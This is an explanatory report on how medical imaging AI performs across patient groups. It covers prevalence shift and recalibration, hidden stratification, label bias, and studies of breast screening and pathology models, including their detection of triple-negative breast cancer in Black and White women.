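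They tested this on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. With unaltered data, discarding group information left accuracy about the same or reduced it. They then corrupted one group's training data and tested the models on clean data. Discarding group information helped that group only when the corruption had changed how the images looked and the images strongly revealed which group a patient belonged to. The experiment shows that the kind of shift between training and test data matters, but because the corruptions were artificial, it doesn't show how often the method would help in hospitals.

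### What happens when triple-negative cancer is more common?

Suppose a model classifies breast tumours as triple-negative or not, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and suppose that neither figure changes between populations. The results for 1,000 tumours would be:

| TNBC share | TNBC flagged | Other cancers flagged | Flagged tumours that are TNBC | Cleared tumours that are TNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
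| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |

As TNBC becomes more common, the share of flagged tumours that really are triple-negative (the positive predictive value) rises from 50% to 90%. Negative results become less reliable, because the model clears fewer tumours but misses more TNBC cases. A hospital that relied on the 1.2% figure from a population with little TNBC would trust negative results too much in a population with more.

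The model's probabilities also become wrong. Bayes' theorem shows how to correct them, using odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

odds after seeing the image = likelihood ratio × odds before seeing the image

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a TNBC produces an image like this one than another breast cancer does. The odds before seeing the image depend only on the TNBC share. In a pure prevalence shift, that share changes but each type of cancer looks the same as before, so the likelihood ratio stays the same.

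For example, suppose a model learned from data with a 10% TNBC share and gives a tumour a score of 0.30. Those are odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. The odds before seeing the image were 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111, so the likelihood ratio is 0.429 / 0.111 = 3.86. In a population with a 20% share, the starting odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The new odds are 3.86 × 0.25 = 0.96, which is a probability of 0.49. The general formula is:

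new odds = old odds × [new share / (1 − new share)] ÷ [old share / (1 − old share)]

This prior-odds correction can also lower a score. If a model was trained on the Michigan hospital's African American patients, 41% of whom had TNBC, a score of 0.50 should fall to 0.26 when the model is used among patients of whom 20% have TNBC.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction to evaluate medical models, and notes that it requires the original scores to be meaningful probabilities. AUC cannot show whether the correction is needed, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which the correction does not change.

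Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, 2023) measured how uncorrected prevalence shift affects models in 30 medical image tasks. They started with test sets in which every class was equally common, then sampled new ones in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. As the imbalance grew, the models' probabilities became less accurate, and thresholds chosen on the original data were no longer the best ones. Without recalibration, accuracy differed from the original test result by as much as 18 percentage points. The images in each class came from the same source throughout, so the experiment isolates the effect of prevalence, whereas a move to a new hospital would usually change other things too.

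Developers rarely deal with differences in prevalence. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers using the same datasets as their study explicitly mentioned recalibration. Their own method needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, not newly labelled images, though using it in a hospital brings further difficulties.

### When the correction makes things worse

The prior-odds correction fails if the disease also looks different in the new population. Suppose the image in the example, which was 3.86 times as common in TNBC as in other cancers, is only twice as common in TNBC in the new population. If TNBC makes up 20% of cancers there, the true probability of TNBC is 0.33, but the correction gives 0.49. Castro and colleagues conclude that presentation shift cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about how the appearance has changed. Without those assumptions, developers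 need labelled images from the new population.

It can be hard to tell which shift has happened. A hospital that doesn't know its TNBC share can estimate it from the model's outputs and known error rates. The classifier in the table flags 18% of tumours when the share is 10% and 26% when it is 20%, so a hospital where it flags 26% might conclude that the local share is 20%. But if a change in equipment lowered the specificity from 90% to 81%, the model would also flag about 26% at an unchanged share of 10%. Correcting for a 20% share would then raise every score in a model that was already flagging too many tumours.

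*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this kind of mistake can drastically damage calibration. It proposes a method that sorts shifts in imaging data into changes in prevalence, changes in the images, and mixtures of both. Ancestry-linked differences will often be mixtures, since a population can have both more triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC) and later diagnosis.

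### How much can the mix of subtypes explain?

The overall sensitivity of a model that detects breast cancer of any type depends on the mix of subtypes. Suppose the model detects 75% of TNBC and 92% of other breast cancers in every group of women. If TNBC makes up 10% of a group's cancers, overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 75% = 90.3%. If TNBC makes up 20%, overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 75% = 88.6%. Doubling the TNBC share therefore lowers sensitivity by only 1.7 percentage points.

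Overall sensitivity equals the sensitivity for other cancers minus the TNBC share times the difference between the two sensitivities. When the subtype sensitivities are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's overall sensitivity from the other's leaves:

gap between groups = difference in TNBC shares × difference in subtype sensitivities

Here the gap is 0.10 × 17 = 1.7 points. In the Canadian data described earlier, the TNBC share was 21.8% in Central and West African women and 9.9% in White women, which would give a gap of 2.0 points. Even if the model missed every TNBC and detected 92% of other cancers, a 10-point difference in shares would produce a gap of only 9.2 points.

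Subtype mix alone therefore rarely explains a large racial gap in sensitivity. If researchers measured a gap of 8 points in this example, about 6 would have to come from something else, such as differences in how the same subtype looks, in equipment, or in the scores the model gives each group. Subtype mix also cannot explain a gap in specificity, because specificity depends only on women without cancer. Differences in stage mix can matter more, because late diagnosis can change how every subtype looks.

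Pfohl and colleagues recommend a similar method. They reweight the whole population to match a subgroup on some characteristic, such as disease status, and then check whether the performance gap remains. They also warn that such comparisons can hide a badly trained model. In this example, subtype mix fully explains the 1.7-point gap, but the model may detect only 75% of TNBC because its developers trained it on too few examples. More training data might then reduce the gap.

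### Failures hidden by a good average

A 17-point weakness on TNBC would be easy to miss if nobody had recorded the tumours' subtypes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied hidden stratification, where a single label, such as "cancer", covers several forms of a disease that nobody has labelled separately. The average can then hide poor results on one form. For example, if a rare form makes up 5% of cases, a model that detects 94% of the common form and only 14% of the rare one still has an overall sensitivity of 90%.

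Such failures are more likely when training examples are scarce. Training reduces the average error, so it favours the common forms of a disease. A small sample also represents the disease's variation poorly. If a model has only 20 examples of a rare tumour and most happen to come from dense breasts, it may learn to associate the tumour with dense tissue and miss it in less dense tissue. Scarcity also affects the threshold, because developers usually tune it on data in which the common forms dominate.

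Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays. Its sensitivity was 91.1% for cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total, and 90.0% for subtle fractures, which made up 6%. Those rates imply that about 7 of the model's roughly 12 misses were cervical fractures.

A model can, however, recognise a rare finding better than a common one. In a dataset of limb X-rays, images showing metal hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model recognised them with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of 0.76. Its signs were subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. A low share of TNBC in the training data is therefore a reason to test a model on TNBC, but it doesn't show that the model will fail.

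A model can also learn to rely on signs of treatment rather than signs of disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in one model's test set already had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. It had probably learned partly to recognise the drains, so it did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

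Checking results by race is a poor way to find a failure on a subtype. In the breast cancer example, a 17-point difference between subtypes becomes a 1.7-point difference between racial groups. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, detecting the racial difference would take about 5,000 cancers per group, while detecting the subtype difference would take about 70 of each type.

Comparing subtypes directly requires subtype labels, which many image archives lack. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for protecting the worst-served subgroup typically assume that developers already know the subgroups or can approximate them. When developers can't do either, automatically grouping similar images can help. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped collapsed-lung images by the model's internal features and found drains in 84% of a low-error group and 17% of a high-error group. The same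 technique barely separated degenerative joint disease from other abnormalities in the limb X-rays, so it can't replace labels.

### Labelling errors can hide in the test set

If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model may learn to miss it too. Jones and Glocker tested this by relabelling a random 25% of one group's positive training images as negative, then testing the models on correctly labelled images. The harm depended on how easily a model could identify the group from an image. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the group was hard to identify, because the model learned one rule for everyone and the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones. When the group was easy to identify, the model could learn a separate, faulty rule for it, and the group's accuracy tended to fall more.

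Models can easily detect race from chest X-rays. Those trained to distinguish White from non-White patients had AUCs of about 0.94 and 0.95 in two large collections. The AUC for distinguishing men from women in retinal photographs was only 0.64. The risk from biased labels therefore depends on the type of image as well as on the labels.

The problem is difficult to detect because hospitals rarely have a perfectly labelled test set. Suppose 100 patients in a group have a disease, but doctors recorded 25 of them as healthy. Against those records, a model that correctly identifies all 100 appears to make 25 false alarms, while one that repeats the doctors' mistakes appears perfect. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) raised this objection to a study which reported that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed historically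 underserved groups. That study had split the same collections into training and test sets, so any label bias would be in both.

Bernhardt and colleagues claim only that the study could not show whether the models were fair. Prevalence also differed between the groups. In one collection, between 7% and 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no abnormal finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for younger women. Resampling, reweighting or different thresholds can correct for such differences, but not for systematic mislabelling. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that the most effective remedy for mislabelling, and perhaps the only one, is to label the images again.

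### Why equal AUCs can hide unequal sensitivity

A group's AUC depends only on how the model ranks the patients in it, while sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whose scores pass the threshold. Suppose five women with cancer have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five women without it have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The woman with cancer has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. At a threshold of 0.45, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 80%.

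Now suppose that in another group every score is 0.2 lower. The ranking is the same, so the AUC is still 0.96. But at the same threshold, sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 100%. The model misses more cancers in the second group and gives more false alarms in the first, although it separates sick from healthy women equally well in both.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) reports a similar pattern for chest X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, but with the same threshold for both groups, its sensitivity was 68% for Black patients and 76% for White patients. Its false positive rate was also lower for Black patients (17% versus 21%), as would be expected if their scores were lower overall.

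Lower scores were probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers resampled the test data to make the groups more comparable, the false positive rates were almost equal, at 20% and 21%, but the model still recognised fewer of the positive images from Black patients at the threshold used (sensitivity was 68%, against 77%). The small difference in AUC, now 0.84 and 0.86, does not make this obvious. In a much larger comparison, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found that racial differences within a hospital were mostly in false positive rates rather than in AUC.

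Unequal sensitivity does not prove that a model is faulty, though. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups when the disease is more common or looks different in one of them. Suppose TNBC makes up 20% of cancers in one group and 10% in another, and a model correctly accounts for this. The tumour from the earlier example would have a 0.49 probability of being TNBC in the first group and 0.30 in the second. At a threshold of 0.40, the model would flag it only in the first group. That group would have higher sensitivity and lower specificity, even though the probabilities were correct for both.

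## Do breast imaging models miss triple-negative cancers, and do they perform worse for Black women?

Breast imaging models sometimes miss triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC) when it looks like a harmless lump. Most TNBC looks suspicious, however, and recent ultrasound software flags more than 90% of cases. Large tests of screening models have mostly found similar performance in Black and White women, although one commercial model gave more false alarms for Black women. The evidence on TNBC and on race comes from separate comparisons, so it doesn't show how well these models detect TNBC in Black women.

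### Why triple-negative cancer can look harmless

Radiologists judge a breast lump partly by its outline. Many cancers grow unevenly into the surrounding tissue, which gives them irregular shapes and blurred or spiky edges. Benign lumps, such as fluid-filled cysts and solid fibroadenomas, are usually round or oval with a smooth, sharp edge, and TNBC can look like a benign lump. Some cancers also contain calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that look white on a mammogram. TNBC tends to have few of them, probably because it often skips the early stage in which abnormal cells stay inside the milk ducts. Wilkinson and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to 18% of TNBC may be misdiagnosed on mammograms for these reasons.

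Only a minority of TNBCs have smooth edges. In *Training AI to Improve Distinction of Triple-Negative Invasive Breast Cancer*, Berg, Bandos and colleagues (2026) examined ultrasound images of 475 TNBCs no larger than 2 cm. Radiologists described 60% as irregular. Only 54 (11%) had benign features, meaning they were round or oval with a smooth edge, or looked like a type of cyst. Berg and colleagues cite two other studies, which found smooth edges on ultrasound in 3% and 19% of TNBCs. In the study that found 3%, benign features were more common in Black women than in White women, but the difference could have been due to chance.

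TNBC also grows quickly, so it is more likely to become dangerous between screening appointments. Wilkinson and colleagues give a doubling time of 7.5 months, compared with nine months for hormone-receptor-positive cancer. If those figures refer to volume, as doubling times usually do, a TNBC would grow about ninefold in two years and a receptor-positive cancer about sixfold. The difference in diameter would be smaller, because a ninefold increase in volume only about doubles the diameter.

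Both problems combined in one patient in the ultrasound study, a 54-year-old woman with a new, smooth, 5 mm mass that doctors took for a simple cyst. Eighteen months later it measured 22 mm on ultrasound and proved to be a high-grade triple-negative cancer.

### Ultrasound software retrained on triple-negative cancers

Berg and colleagues tried to train Koios DS, a commercial program, to distinguish triple-negative breast cancer from common benign masses. Its manufacturer, Koios Medical, had already trained it on more than a million breast ultrasound images. A radiologist selects a mass, and the program scores it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as suspicious. The program does not search for masses itself.

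The researchers collected images of 1,771 masses, one per woman, from five American medical centres. Of these masses, 497 were cancers, including the 475 TNBCs, and 1,274 were benign, mostly cysts. They used 1,446 masses to retrain the program and the other 325 to test it.

Across both sets, the retrained program flagged 458 of the 475 TNBCs (96.4%). It flagged 46 of the 54 with benign features (85%) and 412 of the other 421 (98%), so it did worse on the tumours that the retraining was meant to help with. With only 54 such tumours, the true detection rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 92%.

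These percentages probably overstate the program's performance, because they include the images used for retraining. The 325 held-out masses give a fairer test. The comparison is with radiologists' ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks.

| Method | Cancers flagged, of 95 | Benign masses cleared, of 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 93 | 147 (64%) |
| Program, threshold 0.50 | 93 | 163 (71%) |
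| Program, threshold 0.23 | 95 | 117 (51%) |
| Radiologists and program combined | 93 | 171 (74%) |

Both cancers that the program missed at the standard threshold were high-grade TNBCs with benign features. If such tumours were spread evenly between the two sets, about ten of them were in the held-out set, so the program missed roughly two in ten. The lower threshold would have caught both but also flagged 46 more benign masses.

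Radiologists had rated both of these tumours as suspicious using information the program did not have. One tumour had shown up on an MRI scan, and the other had looked suspicious on a mammogram. Of the 475 TNBCs, 54 had benign features, and radiologists flagged 53 of those. This suggests that a doctor should not dismiss other warning signs because of a low score, but it doesn't show that radiologists read ultrasound images better than the program.

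The combined method kept the radiologists' sensitivity and reduced false alarms from 83 to 59. But the researchers calculated this result with a formula, and no radiologist reread the images with the program's scores, so the study does not show how doctors would respond to them.

An earlier version of the program had done much worse on masses found by screening ultrasound. Its AUC was 0.77 on 319 masses, compared with 0.97 for the retrained version on its held-out set, and it flagged four of seven cancers with smooth edges. These results do not measure the effect of retraining, because the two versions were tested on different masses and seven cancers is a very small sample. Another study that Berg and colleagues cite tested a different version on 345 TNBCs. It flagged 96.5% of them, almost exactly the same share as the retrained program.

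Koios employees co-wrote the study, though the other authors kept full control of the data and analysis. The results also depend on how the researchers chose the masses. More than a quarter were cancers, whereas in an earlier screening trial only 6 of 745 masses that radiologists rated "probably benign" proved malignant. A program with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce far more false alarms per cancer in ordinary screening.

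Berg and colleagues recorded race but did not report accuracy by race. Because of how they selected cases, 91 of the 188 masses from Black women were malignant (48%), compared with 299 of 1,146 from White women (26%). A program that could recognise race from an ultrasound image might learn to give Black women higher scores, which would raise both sensitivity and false alarms. The study did not test for this.

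### A mammogram classifier with an AUC of 0.984

*AI calls the bluff* (Mendes, Mota and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, reports even better results on mammograms. It used 566 images from three English hospitals and screening centres, 289 showing TNBC and 277 showing benign lesions. The researchers cropped each image around the lesion and trained a neural network to tell TNBC from benign lesions.

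On 114 test images, the network had an AUC of 0.984. It recognised 49 of 52 TNBCs (94%) and 57 of 62 benign lesions (92%). One experienced radiologist, who judged the same cases without any other information about the patients, recognised 71% of the TNBCs and 60% of the benign lesions.

This result does not show how the network would perform in screening. Somebody had already found and marked every lesion, so the network never had to search a whole breast or recognise a normal mammogram. It also never had to deal with other kinds of breast cancer.

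The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common TNBC is. About half the test images showed TNBC, and 91% of the network's positive results were correct. If 10 of every 1,000 lesions were TNBC, the network would flag about 9 of them and 80 benign lesions, so only about 10% of its positive results would be correct.

The score may also be inflated because the researchers chose their image-processing methods and training settings by comparing them on all 566 images, then set aside 20% of the same images for the final test. The test images therefore influenced the network's design. Testing on images from a fourth hospital would have avoided this problem.

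Age may also have helped the network identify TNBC. The women with TNBC were on average about five years older than those with benign lesions (66.7 versus 61.8), and breast tissue changes with age. Heatmaps showed that for TNBC masses the network relied mainly on the tissue around the lesion. Mendes and colleagues interpret this as detection of the tumour's subtle effects on nearby tissue, but the network could also have been picking up age-related differences.

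The comparison with the radiologist is hard to interpret too. In practice, a radiologist can compare a mammogram with earlier ones and order an ultrasound. One radiologist's results also can't establish how well radiologists in general would do.

### Missed cancers in Black and White women

In the Atlanta study by Woo and colleagues, the model detected 91.8% of the suspicious patches from White women and 93.1% of those from Black women. After adjustment for age, breast density and the type of finding, Black women's risk of a miss was 0.92 times that of White women (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.06), which is compatible with no difference. Black women were well represented in the training data, so the study doesn't show how a model performs when its training data include few of them.

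A test of a commercial model gives better evidence on that question. Lunit, a South Korean company, trained the model to read tomosynthesis, a type of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. The patients in the training data were 4% Black and 85% White. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 163,449 examinations from the same Atlanta hospitals, 46% of them from Black women. The overall AUC was 0.91, with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 93%. Performance did not differ significantly by race.

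This study is fairly strong evidence that under-representation does not always cause a large gap, even though some of its authors work for Lunit. It cannot rule out a small gap, because with 653 cancers in Black women and 619 in White women, the margin of error for a difference in sensitivity is about five percentage points. In the previous section's example, doubling the share of TNBC lowered overall sensitivity by only 1.7 points, which this study would probably not have detected.

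The test also counted only cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The researchers separately analysed interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screen. The model flagged 33 of the 105 interval cancers. Only 43 of the 105 were in Black women, too few for a useful comparison by race. TNBC grows quickly, so it is more likely than other breast cancers to appear between screens. Leaving out interval cancers may therefore hide some of a model's failures on TNBC.

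The model was weakest on calcifications (AUC 0.80) and on cancers that had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules (0.85). Neither is typical of TNBC, so these weaknesses should affect TNBC less than other breast cancers. Other screening software seems to miss some TNBC. A table in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* appears to list four missed cancers that lacked oestrogen receptors and did not overproduce HER2, but it does not give their progesterone-receptor status, so they may not all be triple-negative.

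Two other American studies also found no significant racial difference, but they provide weaker evidence. One tested Hologic software on 7,519 tomosynthesis examinations, a third of them showing cancer, and found similar performance across racial groups, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hologic promotes research on AI breast cancer detection*. The other, *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, included only patients who later had a biopsy, and with just 202 of them, it could easily have missed a large difference.

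### Two British studies of the same model

The largest British test, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), used a Google model on mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. It followed the women for 39 months. The model flagged 54% of the women who had or later developed cancer, while the first specialist to read the images flagged 44%. Both figures are low because many of the cancers emerged only between screens or at the next one. The model flagged 91% of the cancers found at the original screen.

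Kelly and colleagues compared the model with the first human reader in each ethnic group and found no notable differences between groups. If cancers were harder to see in one group, both the model and the reader would miss more of them, and this comparison would still show no difference. The comparison can show whether replacing a reader with the model would disadvantage a group, but not whether the model works equally well for all groups.

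Some groups were also very small. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the model's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, but with only 21 cancers, that is a difference of one case. Kelly and colleagues also had to exclude women with neither a follow-up screen nor a cancer diagnosis, which they note may have removed women who had difficulty attending regular screening.

Equipment had a much clearer effect than ethnicity. The model flagged 10.9% of women scanned on one newer type of Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older type. If two ethnic groups tended to attend clinics with different machines, the same threshold could produce different results for them even if their breasts and cancers looked alike.

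Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same model on 45,602 women at two London centres and also found no notable ethnic differences. This is probably not independent evidence, because the two studies seem to have included many of the same women. The numbers of women and cancers nearly match those at two of Kelly and colleagues' five services.

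About 4,100 of the women were Black. At the study's average cancer rate, roughly 65 of them would have had or developed cancer. If a fifth of those cancers were triple-negative, the same share as among Black American women, the study included only about 13 triple-negative cancers in Black women.

Warren and colleagues also tested what happens when doctors can overrule the model. In British screening, two people usually read each mammogram, and other specialists settle disagreements. When the model replaced the second reader, the model or the first reader flagged 32% of the women who later had an interval cancer, compared with 15% for two human readers. After specialist review, the figures fell to 9% and 6%. Most of the model's early detections were therefore lost at review. This matters for TNBC because specialists may be especially likely to dismiss a flagged mass that looks benign.

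### False alarms and breast density

Researchers at Duke University found a racial difference in false alarms when they ran a commercial model on 4,855 tomosynthesis examinations from women who were not diagnosed with breast cancer in the following two years. About a quarter of the women were Black. False positives were significantly more likely in Black women, and less likely in Asian women, than in White women, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024). Because none of the women had cancer, the study could not measure how often the model misses tumours. If the model gave Black women higher scores in general, it might also miss fewer of their cancers.

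Breast density varies between groups and may cause false alarms. Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. Overlapping normal tissue can therefore resemble a mass or hide a real tumour. Radiologists grade density from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense).

Woo and colleagues found that breast density was the main predictor of false positives. Compared with the fattiest breasts, the risk was 1.9 times as high in density grade C and 2.5 times as high in grade D. After adjusting for density and age, Black women's risk was only 1.06 times that of White women (interval 0.95 to 1.17). A group with denser breasts on average would have more false positives even if women of the same density had the same risk in every group.

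Density does not fully explain the Duke results, however. Breasts usually become less dense with age, but women aged 71 to 80 had more false positives than women in their fifties, and women in their forties had fewer, so something else must have raised older women's scores. For example, a 59-year-old Black woman received a score of 96 because the model wrongly flagged calcium in her blood vessels as suspicious.

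Past operations and biopsies could also contribute. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* analysed 24,427 screening mammograms and found that the false positive rate was roughly twice as high in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips (small markers left at a biopsy site), while sensitivity stayed at 90% or more. In the Atlanta data used by Brown-Mulry and colleagues, Black women had 46% of the normal screening examinations but 53% of the examinations that led to a benign biopsy. If Black women at Duke had also had more previous biopsies, that could explain some of their extra false alarms.

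### Models that predict future cancer

Risk models estimate a woman's chance of developing cancer from a mammogram on which doctors have found nothing. Santeramo, Zubarev and Jug (2026), in *Mamadino*, compared their own model, MamaDino, with a widely studied one called Mirai. Their main test used mammograms from 525 British women who developed cancer within about three years and 1,050 who did not. They reported AUCs by ethnicity and by cancer subtype:

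| Group | MamaDino (95% interval) | Mirai (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.72 (0.69–0.76) | 0.73 (0.69–0.76) |
| Asian women | 0.80 (0.72–0.88) | 0.66 (0.56–0.76) |
| Black women | 0.77 (0.62–0.92) | 0.84 (0.73–0.95) |
| Receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancers | 0.75 (0.72–0.79) | 0.73 (0.69–0.76) |
| Triple-negative cancers | 0.57 (0.42–0.71) | 0.49 (0.34–0.64) |

Neither model did clearly worse for Black women, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a substantial difference in either direction. Both models were close to chance for TNBC. This would make sense if fast-growing tumours leave few signs on a mammogram taken three years earlier, but the result is based on only 15 TNBCs. In a second test at Oxford, with 17 TNBCs, the AUCs were 0.60 for MamaDino and 0.71 for Mirai.

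Results for high-grade cancers, a larger group that includes most TNBC, are also mixed. In the main test, MamaDino had an AUC of 0.64 for high-grade cancers and 0.79 for intermediate-grade ones, and Mirai had a similar gap. The difference almost disappeared at Oxford. It is uncertain whether risk models are generally worse at predicting TNBC. If they are, using them to lengthen the time between screening appointments could delay the diagnosis of TNBC.

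### What happens when the racial mix of the training data changes?

The studies so far tested finished models, so they cannot show how the training data affected the results. In *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models*, Huti, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed the training data, using MRI scans from 651 White and 203 Black patients with breast cancer at Duke. Their models used radiomics, which calculates fixed measurements of shape, texture and brightness from an image instead of using features learned by a neural network.

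The models had to decide whether a tumour was luminal A, a common, usually receptor-positive subtype. Huti and colleagues trained them on patients of both races, on White patients only, or on Black patients only, then tested all of them on the same 326 White and 102 Black patients. They repeated this with four sets of measurements. The average accuracies were:

| Training patients | Accuracy for White patients | Accuracy for Black patients |
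|---|---|---|
| 325 White and 101 Black | 66.5% | 60.3% |
| 325 White | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| 101 Black | 57.3% | 60.8% |

The results show the pattern that representation bias would produce. Leaving Black patients out of the training data lowered accuracy for Black patients by about three points and hardly affected White patients. Training on only 101 Black patients gave about the same accuracy for Black patients as training on all 426.

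However, accuracy is a poor measure here because the mix of subtypes differed. Luminal A tumours made up 68% of cases in White patients and 53% in Black patients. A model that labelled every tumour luminal A, without using the images, would therefore be 15 points more accurate for White patients. None of the models exceeded 68% accuracy for White patients. Training on Black patients, whose tumours were less often luminal A, could also have made a model less likely to assign that label, which would lower its accuracy mainly for White patients. Huti and colleagues weighted the training data to reduce this problem, but readers would need the sensitivity and specificity for each race to tell whether this worked.

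The differences are also small for a test with 102 Black patients, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of nearly 10 points. An earlier analysis of the same dataset found no significant difference between White patients and all others. Huti and colleagues say the cause of the gap is not yet established. The experiment therefore suggests the racial mix of the training data matters, but it does not show how much.

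The task was also not to recognise TNBC. Other MRI models have done that fairly well, and the review *Artificial Intelligence in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* reports AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96. But those models classify tumours that doctors have already diagnosed as cancer, which is a different task from noticing a TNBC that looks like a cyst.

### Triple-negative cancer in Black women

No known study reports a breast imaging model's sensitivity for TNBC separately in Black and White women. Berg and colleagues recorded both race and subtype, and Santeramo and colleagues did so for many of their patients, but neither group reported results for the two combined.

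A model can have the same overall sensitivity in Black and White women but miss a larger share of triple-negative breast cancers (TNBCs) in Black women. For example, a model might detect 60% of TNBCs and 95% of other cancers in Black women, and 79% of TNBCs and 89% of other cancers in White women. If TNBC makes up 20% of Black women's cancers and 10% of White women's, overall sensitivity is 88% in both groups. Comparing sensitivity by race alone would show no difference, and comparing it by subtype alone would show only that the model is weaker on TNBC.

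Researchers could run a first test by adding receptor results to an existing collection. About two thirds of the cancers in the Atlanta tomosynthesis study were invasive. If 20% of the invasive cancers in Black women and 10% of those in White women were triple-negative, the collection would contain roughly 87 triple-negative cancers in Black women and 41 in White women. That would probably be enough to detect a 25-point gap in sensitivity, but not a gap of 5 or 10 points.

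## How do models that read tissue slides perform across racial groups?

Models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides have often been less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. In the best-known comparison, the gap in AUC ranged from 3 to 16 percentage points across tasks. By contrast, large tests of breast screening models mostly found no clear racial difference. Newer models have narrowed the gaps but not closed them. Tissue differs somewhat with ancestry, but it is uncertain how much of the gaps this explains.

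### From a slide to a diagnosis

After a biopsy or an operation, a laboratory cuts the tissue into very thin slices and stains them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. A scanned slide is far too large for a neural network to process in one go, so slide models work on small pieces. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, used a typical design on 1.3 million slides from Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York:

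1. Software discards background and pen marks and cuts the rest of the image into tiles, up to 100,000 per case.
2. A pretrained network converts each tile into a list of 384 numbers, called features, which summarise what the tile looks like.
3. The model combines all the tiles' features into one list by taking a weighted average. This step is called pooling, and the weights are called attention.
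4. A final layer converts the combined list into a probability for each possible label.

Developers usually supply one label per slide or case and do not mark where the tumour is, so the model has to learn which tiles matter. If a slide has 10,000 tiles and 100 of them contain tumour, those 100 contribute 1% of a simple average. If the model instead gives each tumour tile 200 times the weight of any other tile, they contribute 20,000 / (20,000 + 9,900), or 67%.

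Differences in how tumours look can cause errors at more than one step. The features may describe unfamiliar tissue poorly, or the model may give too little weight to the most informative tiles because similar tiles were rare in its training data.

### Gaps of 3 to 16 points

Vaidya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, made the first comprehensive comparison of how slide models perform across patient groups. They trained models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and EBRAINS, a brain tumour collection. Data in both come mainly from White patients. They tested the models on slides from more than 4,300 patients in TCGA and at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston.

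The models had to tell apart the two main microscopic types of breast cancer (ductal and lobular) and of lung cancer (adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), and to predict whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, had a mutation in the gene IDH1, which affects treatment. With common modelling methods, the AUC was higher for White patients than for Black patients by 3.0 points for breast cancer, 10.9 for lung cancer and 16.0 for the IDH1 mutation. None of these tasks involved recognising triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC).

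Mass General Brigham's press release, *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, gives 3.7 for breast cancer and describes all three figures as differences in correct classifications. The paper's abstract gives 3.0 for breast cancer and reports all three as differences in AUC. The lung result therefore means that when the model compares two random patients, one with each lung cancer type, it ranks them correctly about 11 fewer times in 100 for Black patients.

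Different proportions of the two lung cancer types could not by themselves produce this gap, because AUC does not depend on those proportions. The gap must come from differences in how the tissue looks or how doctors labelled it, from hospital-specific staining (covered in a later section), or from chance.

The gaps could well be due to chance, because some groups were small. For example, if a group had 20 patients with a mutation and 20 without, an AUC of 0.85 would have a margin of error of about 12 points. A measured gap of 16 points could then easily reflect a true gap of 5 or 25.

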